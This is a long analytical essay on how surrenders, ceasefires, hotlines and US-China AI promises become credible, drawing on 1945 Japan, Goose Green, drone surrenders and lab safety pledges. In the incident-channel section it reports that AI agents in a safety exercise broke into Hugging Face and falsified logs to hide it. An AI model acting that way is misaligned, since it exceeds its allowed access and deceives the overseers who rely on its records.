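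Mori's stamp made the order look genuine, but the rest of the army did not join the revolt. The most senior generals had already signed an agreement to carry out the Emperor's decision, and the general who commanded the Tokyo region refused to help the rebels. When the Guards colonel discovered that the army did not support the plot, he told Hatanaka to leave the palace. The revolt was over by eight in the morning. Frank attributes its failure above all to Anami, who opposed the surrender terms but would not support the coup, and killed himself that night.

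### From the broadcast to the front line

At noon on 15 August Japanese radio played the recording. Few listeners had ever heard the Emperor's voice. He said in formal court language that Japan had accepted the Allies' declaration, without using the word "surrender".

MacArthur, the new Supreme Commander, was meanwhile trying to reach Tokyo by radio from Manila. Military Review's *Surrender on the Air* describes how his operators called Japanese stations on the stations' own frequencies, interrupted their traffic with Geneva and Singapore, and had a battleship repeat the call on the international distress frequency. Japanese operators ignored the calls for more than ten hours, and the first to respond apparently mistook Manila for a Japanese station and began sending it encrypted messages. Japan's government had already agreed to surrender, so the delay probably arose because nobody had told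 the radio operators to expect a call, and a hotline would have avoided it.

The broadcast told the nation about the decision but did not order the forces to stop fighting. The Emperor issued that order 28 hours later, at 4 p.m. on 16 August. At about noon that day, Japanese aircraft attacked Allied transports off Shikoku. Tokyo reported the attack to MacArthur, explained that the order had not yet gone out, and asked the Allies to stay away from the coast until it had taken full effect.

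The Japanese government also told MacArthur how long the order would take to reach its forces. It expected two days in Japan, six in China, Manchuria, Korea and most of the south, eight on the island of Bougainville, and twelve in New Guinea and the Philippines, where it could not say when or whether the order would reach front-line units. These estimates made later violations easier to interpret. Shooting in the Philippines on 20 August was consistent with an honest surrender, but shooting near Tokyo that day would have been more worrying. A government that promised to pause its AI projects or recall its autonomous weapons could also say in advance which sites and units would comply late.

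Some commanders had heard about the surrender and rejected it. American radio intelligence intercepted messages from the commanders in China and the southern region saying they would not comply. Together they led a quarter to a third of all Japanese servicemen, according to the National WWII Museum. The Emperor sent members of his family to Manchuria, China and the south as his personal representatives, and the commanders gave way. A prince was much harder to fake than a radio message, and he could answer an officer who suspected that the Emperor had acted under duress.

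The princes carrying the order needed the enemy's help to fly safely. Tokyo sent MacArthur their routes, aircraft types and markings, and he promised to take precautions for their safety. Japan had to get this message through to the Allies before the order could reach its own armies.

### White aircraft with green crosses

MacArthur also told Japan to send envoys to Manila to receive his instructions. Their flight was dangerous because they would arrive in the same type of bomber that Japan had been packing with explosives for suicide attacks (Historic Wings, *Surrender Flight to Ie Shima*, 2015).

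MacArthur's instructions required the aircraft to be unarmed and white, with green crosses that a pilot could recognise at 500 yards. Tokyo had to broadcast the route, altitude and timing six hours ahead, and the envoys could not take off until Manila had acknowledged the broadcast. They had to approach Ie Shima, a small island near Okinawa, on a fixed heading and circle at 1,000 feet or lower until American fighters joined them. The code word was "Bataan", the name of the Philippine peninsula where Japan had defeated American and Filipino troops in 1942.

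He sent all this unencrypted, so the code word was no secret, and the protection came from the combination of signs. A suicide pilot could have learned the code word and painted his aircraft white, but he would also have had to fly the announced route at the announced time, where the Americans were expecting exactly two aircraft.

The arrangements still caused confusion. Japanese officials could not work out which type of aircraft MacArthur meant, and he let them choose another as long as they described it. They also asked what the envoys would have to do, because the wording of the envoys' full powers depended on the answer. MacArthur replied that the envoys would not sign the surrender. Sixteen envoys left on 19 August, two days later than he had demanded.

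A British despatch in The London Gazette reports that Japanese fighters fired on the aircraft carrying Japan's surrender envoys as they left the country, and that the envoys took precautions against another attack on the way home. The aircraft were painted so that American pilots would hold their fire, but the paint would also have made the envoys easy for a mutineer to find.

In Manila the head of the delegation, General Torashiro Kawabe, said that he expected Japan to obey but could not predict how all its soldiers and civilians would react. He asked for more time, and the Americans gave him three days. They also let Japanese officers disarm their own troops, so that soldiers would receive the order from people they were used to obeying. When the first 150 Americans landed near Tokyo on 28 August, the far larger Japanese forces around them still had access to weapons, but no one resisted.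 Japan formally signed the surrender on 2 September.

### Forces out of contact

A surrender or ceasefire is hard to carry out with submarines, because a submerged crew may miss the order and a ship cannot tell a submarine going home from one about to attack. Germany's leader, Admiral Karl Dönitz, ordered his U-boats to stop attacking on 4 May 1945. The next day U-853 sank an American ship off Rhode Island. Nobody knows whether the U-boat's captain had received the order, because American warships then sank the submarine and killed everyone aboard.

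From 8 May the Allies required German submarines at sea to surface, fly a black or blue flag, show lights at night, report their position in plain language and sail on the surface to a named port. A submarine that did this was easy to recognise. It also gave up concealment, which was both its main protection and its main advantage in an attack, so the signal was unattractive to a captain who meant to keep fighting. The Allies gave Japanese submarines similar rules in August, and also required them to stop ten miles from port and wait for a boarding party. The rules could not force a captain to surface if he preferred to hide. U-977 reached Argentina on 17 August, more than three months after Germany's surrender.

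Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda held out on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974. His commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, had told him never to surrender and had promised that the army would come back for him. In late 1945 aircraft dropped leaflets carrying a surrender order from the Japanese general in the Philippines. Onoda and his three companions studied the leaflets and decided they were forgeries. They reached the same conclusion in 1952 about letters and photographs from their families. One companion left the group and two died in clashes. The group killed about 30 islanders.

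Onoda had reason to doubt the leaflets, because an enemy trying to lure him out would have dropped the same ones. In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found him, and Onoda said he would surrender only if a superior officer ordered it. Suzuki took photographs home as proof of the meeting. On 9 March Taniguchi, by then a bookseller, read Onoda his orders in person, and Onoda laid down his weapons.

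Similarly, an autonomous weapon built to reject forged orders to stop may also reject real ones, especially if the office that held the codes no longer exists. Its owners would need to arrange a recall signal in advance, with a backup that would still work if the original military command were lost.

### The white flag and the law

In the law of war, a white flag is a request to communicate, although soldiers often use it to surrender. Under Article 32 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, an envoy is inviolable if one side has authorised them to talk to the other and they advance with a white flag. The enemy commander does not have to receive the envoy, and may detain one who abuses the mission.

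The Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding an enemy who has surrendered, and forbid declaring that there will be no survivors. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions bars attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The ban also covers people the attacker should have recognised, in the circumstances, as out of the fight.

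Soldiers will respect these signals only if the signals are usually genuine. Article 37 of the Protocol therefore prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting them to believe that the law protects someone, while intending to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is perfidy. Camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful ruses because they do not exploit the enemy's respect for the law.

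Under the Hague Regulations, a serious violation of an armistice by one party lets the other denounce it and, in an emergency, resume fighting at once. If private persons violate the armistice on their own initiative, the injured side may demand only punishment or compensation. It is hard to find out quickly whether a violation was the act of the other party or of private persons.

### Goose Green, 1982

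During the Falklands War, British paratroopers attacked an Argentine garrison at Goose Green on 28 May 1982. Late in the battle, some of them saw what they took to be a white flag near the school. Lieutenant Jim Barry went forward to accept a surrender, and Argentine fire killed him and two of his men. Many British soldiers believed the Argentines had used the flag as a trap.

Other accounts suggest a misunderstanding. An Argentine officer, Juan José Gómez Centurión, said he had met a British officer between the lines and that each had expected the other to surrender. In some versions, a distant British machine-gun crew that knew nothing of the meeting fired first. In others, the shots came from Argentines in a different trench who had not seen the flag or did not think it applied to them. The evidence does not settle who fired first.

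In every account that doesn't involve treachery, a few men made a local signal and others took it for a general one. A flag above one trench could commit at most the people in it. Perfidy requires an intention to betray. A soldier who fired because he had never agreed to the flag had no such intention, but the men under fire could not distinguish his act from perfidy.

The garrison's commanders arranged its actual surrender the next morning. Major Chris Keeble, who had taken over the British battalion after its commander's death, sent two Argentine prisoners into the settlement with written terms. The senior Argentine officers met him, agreed, and paraded their men to lay down their weapons. About a thousand surrendered, far more than the British had expected.

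### Which ceasefires last

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Page Fortna studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1946. She used hazard analysis, which estimates how conditions change the risk that fighting will resume at any given time. Peace lasted longer after agreements that included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from third parties or joint commissions to settle disputes.

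Stronger agreements still went with longer peace when Fortna controlled for how decisive the war had been, how deadly it had been and how strong the two sides were. This makes it less likely that the link arises only because states agree to such measures when they already want peace, although 48 cases cannot rule out every other difference between the wars. Her later book on civil wars, *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), concludes that peacekeepers reduce the risk of renewed war by more than half even on a cautious estimate. If that risk were 20% a year, peace would have a 33% chance of lasting five years, and halving the risk to 10% would raise the chance to 59%.

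The Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset, which Govinda Clayton and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 2,202 ceasefires from 109 civil conflicts in 66 countries between 1989 and 2020, including one-sided declarations and spoken deals. That is about 20 per conflict, so few can have ended a war for good. Many were never meant to, since parties also stop shooting for a holiday or to let aid through. A recipient should therefore ask what a ceasefire is for before treating its end as a betrayal.

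Most of the measures in Fortna's study help the parties to interpret or prevent incidents, which are almost certain in a large force. If a ceasefire covers 50 units, and each has an independent 2% chance of missing or ignoring the order, the chance of at least one violation is 64%, even if the leader is sincere. Suppose the rival in the running example starts with a 10% suspicion that the leader is cheating, and a cheat would certainly cause a violation. If the rival knows the 64% figure, one violation raises its suspicion only to 15%, and it waits. If it thinks an honest side would have an incident 5% of the time, its suspicion rises to 69%, and it attacks.

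The Gaza ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, which took effect on 10 October 2025, ran into this problem within days. On 19 October an attack in Rafah, in an area under Israeli control, killed two Israeli soldiers. Hamas's armed wing denied knowledge of the fighting and said it had lost contact in March with its remaining fighters there. Israel held Hamas responsible and carried out air strikes that killed dozens of people, then said it would return to the ceasefire. Hamas would have had reason to say it had lost contact whether or not this was true. The claim would have been more credible if, when the ceasefire began, Hamas had given the mediators a list of units it could not reach, as Japan had in effect done with its timetable.

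### Surrendering to a machine

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloth at a Pioneer drone launched by the battleship *Wisconsin*. The drone carried a camera and no weapons, but the soldiers had learned that its arrival meant shelling from the ship's guns. The drone's operators saw them on their screens, and American forces later collected the prisoners.

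An aircraft cannot easily take prisoners, and armed forces have disagreed about whether people can surrender to one. In February 2007 an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men they were pursuing wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed the men, according to a military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Article 41 of the Protocol contains no exception for aircraft, and it requires a force to release captives it cannot evacuate. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and under its own manual a surrender is valid only if accepting it is feasible.

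Ukraine has made surrendering to a drone feasible more often. In late 2022 its armed forces published instructions for doing so and a hotline that Russian soldiers could contact to arrange it. Near Bakhmut in May 2023 a Russian soldier signalled to an armed drone that he wanted to give up. The pilot dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines while Russian forces fired at him. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported capturing Russian soldiers using only aerial drones and ground robots. In these cases people watched through the cameras, interpreted the gestures and could warn nearby units not to shoot.

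An autonomous weapon would itself have to recognise a gesture of surrender. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that this requirement need not rule out every such weapon. If a weapon strikes soon after launch, its targets have little opportunity to surrender before it hits, as with a missile. They have many opportunities if it searches for targets for hours, so Sparrow expects the use of such a weapon to remain controversial until it can recognise surrender reliably.

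Recognising surrender reliably is harder than a high accuracy figure suggests. Suppose a weapon observes 1,000 soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It recognises 19 of the 20 and kills the other. It also spares 49 of the 980 who are still fighting, so 72% of the people it treats as surrendering are not. A commander who thought it spared too many fighters could require clearer evidence of surrender, but the weapon would then kill more people who had surrendered. A standard beacon or gesture would be easier to detect but also easier to fake, and a soldier who had lost the beacon or never learned the gesture would still be entitled to protection.

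The Protocol also protects anyone who is already in the enemy's power. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Steven Umbrello and Nathan Wood, 2021) argues that soldiers who cannot hurt or escape from a far superior machine may be in its power, and so protected, before they raise their hands. The weapon would then have to judge how helpless its target was, by a standard that differed from one type of machine to another. This would protect soldiers who had no chance to signal, but judging helplessness is harder than recognising a white flag, and an army could exploit the rule by making its soldiers look more helpless than they were.

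## Crisis channels and unwritten promises between Washington and Beijing

A hotline is a communication link that two governments set up before a crisis to avoid delays like the one MacArthur faced when he first called Tokyo in August 1945. It also lets each government verify that a message comes from the other. But it doesn't bind either government, and a leader can still lie over it or ignore a message.

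The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, Washington had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and he had his final answer read out on Moscow radio because diplomatic channels were too slow. The agreement specified a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the equipment at each end. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link carried typed text, which was easier to translate accurately than speech.

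Washington and Moscow used their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to help the ship. Soviet vessels following the fleet could check this against what the aircraft did. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. The hotline authenticated both messages, but each leader still had to decide whether to believe the other.

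### Calls that nobody answered

A hotline works only if someone at the other end is willing and permitted to answer. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador tried for around twelve hours to reach a Chinese official who would speak to him. In 2008 the two countries opened a direct line between their defence ministries, but the problem continued. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that the hotline rang for hours in empty rooms. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

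One common explanation for unanswered hotline calls is that Chinese officers need political approval before they say anything to a foreign government, so they have little to gain by answering the phone. Another is that Beijing thinks hotlines encourage American forces to take risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Better equipment will not solve the problem if China is leaving calls unanswered as a matter of policy.

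Even an answered call may reach the wrong person. China's defence minister handles relations with foreign armed forces, but the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the troops. In 2021 the Pentagon tried and failed to arrange a call with one of the commission's vice-chairmen instead of the minister.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

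A system that could launch missiles without a human order would break the promise. It is less clear whether the promise rules out an AI system that interprets radar data and recommends a launch to a leader with six minutes to decide. The leader would formally be in control but would have little basis for disagreeing. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance, and an outside observer could not tell whether a launch system waits for a human order.

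Washington gave up very little by making the statement, since American policy already required human involvement in these decisions. The statement may still have been sincere, because few leaders want to hand such a decision to a machine. That reluctance could weaken if a government came to fear that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union had that fear in the 1980s and built a system called Perimeter, which would have passed the decision to a small crew in a bunker if it lost contact with the leadership.

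### What the two governments wrote down in September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington in September, each government published its own account of the result. According to the White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used almost the same sentences in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November".

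The difference in names is more revealing than the difference in dates, which hardly matters. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's list of eight understandings does not include this agreement. The promise was trivial, but anyone could check it, and either Xi never made it or his foreign ministry did not keep it.

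The Chinese text adds that the two countries' militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter more than the AI dialogue because it would involve people who command forces.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first round of the dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and the next round was scheduled for 27 November. By early December, there was no public confirmation that it had taken place.

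There was no sign that the incident channel was working either. On 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. By early December 2026, about ten weeks had passed since the Washington summit, which is how long the Moscow link took to go into service after Washington and Moscow signed their agreement.

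### What counts as an incident?

The White House did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which leaves each government to judge which incidents qualify.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several American specialists' views on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models already broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that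 shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might not have led to a call under Chan's threshold.

Triolo also pointed out that neither government can report an incident it does not know about, so each would first have to require its companies to report incidents. This may be hardest for unreleased models. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, explains that China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect how such a company trained its model, but no independent evaluator has a continuing right to monitor work inside the laboratory. American law gives outsiders no such right either.

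A warning is useful only if it lets the victim distinguish an accident from an attack. Suppose an AI agent from a rival's territory shuts down a hospital. The victim initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%, and will retaliate if its estimate stays above 20%. The rival would send a warning 80% of the time after an accident, and 60% of the time after a deliberate attack, as a cover story. A warning then lowers the victim's estimate only to 24%, so the victim still retaliates.

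If each warning had to include technical details that would help the victim stop the agent, an attacker might send one only 20% of the time. A warning would then lower the victim's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate to about 10%, and the victim would hold back, while silence would raise the estimate to 63%. The more informative the channel becomes, the more dangerous it is for an innocent government to stay silent. The details might also reveal how a company's most advanced models work, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

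### The understanding that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of the agreement from that interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

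These are different promises. Both countries have ships with guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, so both may already be breaking the first version. The third would let a commander approve an operation once and leave every later decision to machines. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has answered that question or said which operations count as major.

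VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but reports no remark from him about military decisions. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails", and the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked about the agreement, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

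The leaders could put promises in writing when they wanted to. On the same day in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Xi may have agreed with a general remark by Trump that Bessent later described as a deal. Or both leaders may have meant to make a deal but left it unwritten to keep their generals' options open. Bessent's account is not enough to tell which happened, and the disagreement over "super intelligence" in September is a reason for caution.

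### Could anyone tell if a promise was broken?

Neither government gave up much to make any of these promises, so they are weak evidence that the two governments mean them or will still have reason to keep them later. The promises differ more in whether anyone could detect a breach and whether the people who made them control the conduct they promised.

| Promise | What would break it | Who could detect a breach | Do its makers control the conduct? |
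|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | A system that can launch without a human order | Almost nobody outside the command chain | Xi does; Biden did until January 2025 |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Failure to meet | Anyone | Yes, since Bessent and He only have to hold talks |
| Incident channel (2026) | Failure to open it, or to report a serious incident | Both governments would know if it did not open; only a victim or an insider might know of an unreported incident | Bessent and He command neither forces nor laboratories |
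| Human involvement in military decisions (2026) | Unclear, since Bessent gave three versions | Nobody reliably, because a strike that a machine chose can look like one that a person ordered | Trump and Xi command the forces; Bessent, who announced it, does not |

Trump and Xi have the authority to carry out the last promise, but without an agreed text, an officer who buys or operates autonomous weapons has no rule to apply. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced in September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Frudd also notes that two Senate bills to protect human judgment in such systems have not passed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies. Both militaries therefore have a motive to interpret the understanding narrowly.

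Treasury Secretary Bessent has more influence over AI policy than his title suggests. He leads on relations with China, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department and the National Security Council wrote the Commerce Department's new restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips. The restrictions took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China's Commerce Ministry said they violated understandings between the two leaders. In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a researcher at that ministry charitably attributes the conflict to different American agencies having "different practices", even though Bessent's own department helped write the restrictions.

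### A first step or a false comfort

The argument for these vague promises is that the two governments would probably not have accepted stricter ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each side understand the risks. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, says in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability depend less on the two leaders' friendship. Governments have built on small agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after they agreed on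 the hotline.

The hotline agreement was modest but specific. It specified cable routes and equipment, and operators tested the line constantly, so each side would have noticed at once if the other stopped maintaining it. The AI incident channel could meet the same standard if the two governments named the offices at each end and exchanged regular test messages, but neither government has a comparable way to test the understanding on military decisions.

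Vague promises can also create disputes. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Liu calls the result of the May summit a "mutually useful ambiguity", because both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. The quarrel over chips shows how such ambiguity can later lead to accusations of bad faith. Similarly, if American drones chose their own targets after a single human approval during a crisis, Washington could think it had kept its promise while Beijing saw a breach.

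A promise can also be dangerous if the recipient believes it too readily. Suppose the true chance of domination is 30%, but a vague assurance persuades the rival in the running example that it is 15%. The rival waits and faces an expected loss of 30, when attacking would have meant a loss of 20. No war follows, which is good for everyone else, but the rival is worse off than it knows and may stop asking for inspections that would have protected it. Experience with promises to buy farm goods, which are easier to verify because shipments can be counted, suggests that the two governments should not be so trusting. By November, China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

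### No agreement to slow down

None of these promises limits how fast either country develops AI. After several American AI executives called for slower development, Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. In November he accepted "moderate regulations", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent said the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead".

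China's refusal was less direct. On 14 September, when a reporter asked about the calls for a slowdown, the foreign ministry replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Zhao reads this as an objection to the Americans' framing, since their proposals also included measures to keep China behind. The ministry did not reject any particular method of slowing down, so Trump's claim about China's position goes further than the ministry's statement.

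The two governments also disagree about where any stricter rules should come from. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Beijing wants the United Nations as the main channel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The race can undo the effect of a promise of restraint. In the earlier example, an assurance lowered the chance of domination to 18%, but only because the rival thought there was at most a 50% chance that a decisive advantage was possible. At the press conference where he announced the joint guardrails, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". If a rival took this seriously and raised its estimate from 50% to 70%, the chance of domination would return to 25%, and the rival would attack.

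## What a private AI developer can promise a rival

Neither government will promise to slow down, but the companies that build the models could make that promise themselves. After agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its own training without waiting for a law, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company's government can give it orders, so a rival has to separate the promises the company can keep on its own from those its government can override.

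| Promise | Can the company keep it alone? | What its state could do | How a foreign rival could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Yes | Very little | By looking for the policy |
| Delay its next training run | Yes, unless the state intervenes | Press it to hurry, or take over the work | Through inspection or a leak |
| Stop competing with a safer project and help it | Only if the other project accepts | Object under competition law | With difficulty, because the company decides when the promise applies |
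| Keep serving foreign customers | No | Order it to stop | The service would stop |
| Keep its models out of an attack on the rival | No | Take over the models, or use another company's | Perhaps only when the attack came |

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the unusual commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

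The trigger in OpenAI's charter is vague. A "typical" condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would settle the details case by case. The charter names no judge, so OpenAI would decide whether the other project was safe, shared its values and was close enough. Experts could easily disagree about whether a project's chance was 45% or 55%, and an outsider would need both companies' secrets to check either estimate. If OpenAI gave the other project a 60% chance and itself a 70% chance, it could argue that the other project would not get there first.

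A foreign rival might not want OpenAI to keep this promise. OpenAI would probably not judge a Chinese military project to be value-aligned, so it would most likely help another American company. Suppose the rival in the running example sees a 15% chance that the leading American project will let the United States dominate it, and that OpenAI's researchers and chips would raise that chance to 25%. The merger would then lead the rival to attack when it would otherwise have waited.

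The clause's present status is unclear. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), that leaves it out. He expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise to step aside, but Altman did not expressly revoke the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June. His first principle is to resist the concentration of power, which fits badly with a plan to combine two leading projects. He also expects OpenAI's principles to change, and promises to be open about when, how and why. A rival would therefore be unwise to rely on the clause.

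### If a model can do X, we will do Y

Laboratories more often make if-then commitments. As the Carnegie Endowment explains, the developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay release or development until then. For example, a developer might find that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. It could then release the model only if even determined users reliably failed to get that help, and store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights.

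Under the voluntary frameworks of 2024, the company generally set the threshold, tested the model and judged the protections itself. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model whose risk it still rated "critical" after adding protections, and Anthropic promised to pause when its protections fell behind its models' abilities. Google DeepMind left itself free to choose protections case by case. Tests can also miss an ability if the testers do not prompt the model well. If the tests detected a dangerous ability 80% of the time, the company then acted as promised 90% of the time, and the policy had a 70% chance of still being in force when it mattered, the commitment would work only about half the time.

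In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed a common version of this promise. They included American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to set thresholds above which it considered risks intolerable, and to publish a framework for managing those risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

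The Seoul text gave American and Chinese developers the same obligation, which few government agreements on AI have done. Its deadline was easy to check, and some signatories, including Zhipu, missed it. The promise not to build a model whose risks exceeded certain thresholds was much harder to check because each company set its own.

The leading laboratories have since made their frameworks depend more on what their rivals do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announced the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its protections fell behind. Its new policy separates what it will do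 alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

These changes are understandable, since a company that stops alone may just give the lead to a less careful one. The programs that cooperate only with other cooperative programs follow the same logic. But those programs can read each other's code, whereas a foreign government cannot see whether an American company's competitors have met the condition, or whether the company is using its competitors as an excuse.

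Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still makes a personal version of the old promise. In an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on a change in the company's own beliefs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

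Even if a company kept all these pledges, a rival might still be afraid. The pledges cover accidents, criminals and terrorists, but a model that is safe in all these respects can still give its developer's government a decisive strategic advantage. Protecting the weights from theft could even make matters worse, because a rival that expects to catch up by stealing the model has less reason to attack than one that knows it can't.

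### Two tests of independence

In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised European governments that the company would use every legal means available, including going to court, to contest any government order to suspend or stop its cloud services in Europe. These governments were worried about depending on an American company. Microsoft said it would write the promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to continue the service if its legal challenge failed.

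The promise to sue is credible because Microsoft can keep it without anyone's help, its customers could see whether it had filed a case, and it would lose European business if it had not. But Microsoft cannot promise to win. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. The copies of its code in Switzerland offer more protection because, like chips in escrow, they could still be useful if Microsoft lost in court. But European partners would need the people and equipment to run the code, and Washington might order Microsoft to stop sending updates.

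On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers, late the same evening according to Fortune (2026). Even a company that had promised to sue over such an order might not have reached a judge in time.

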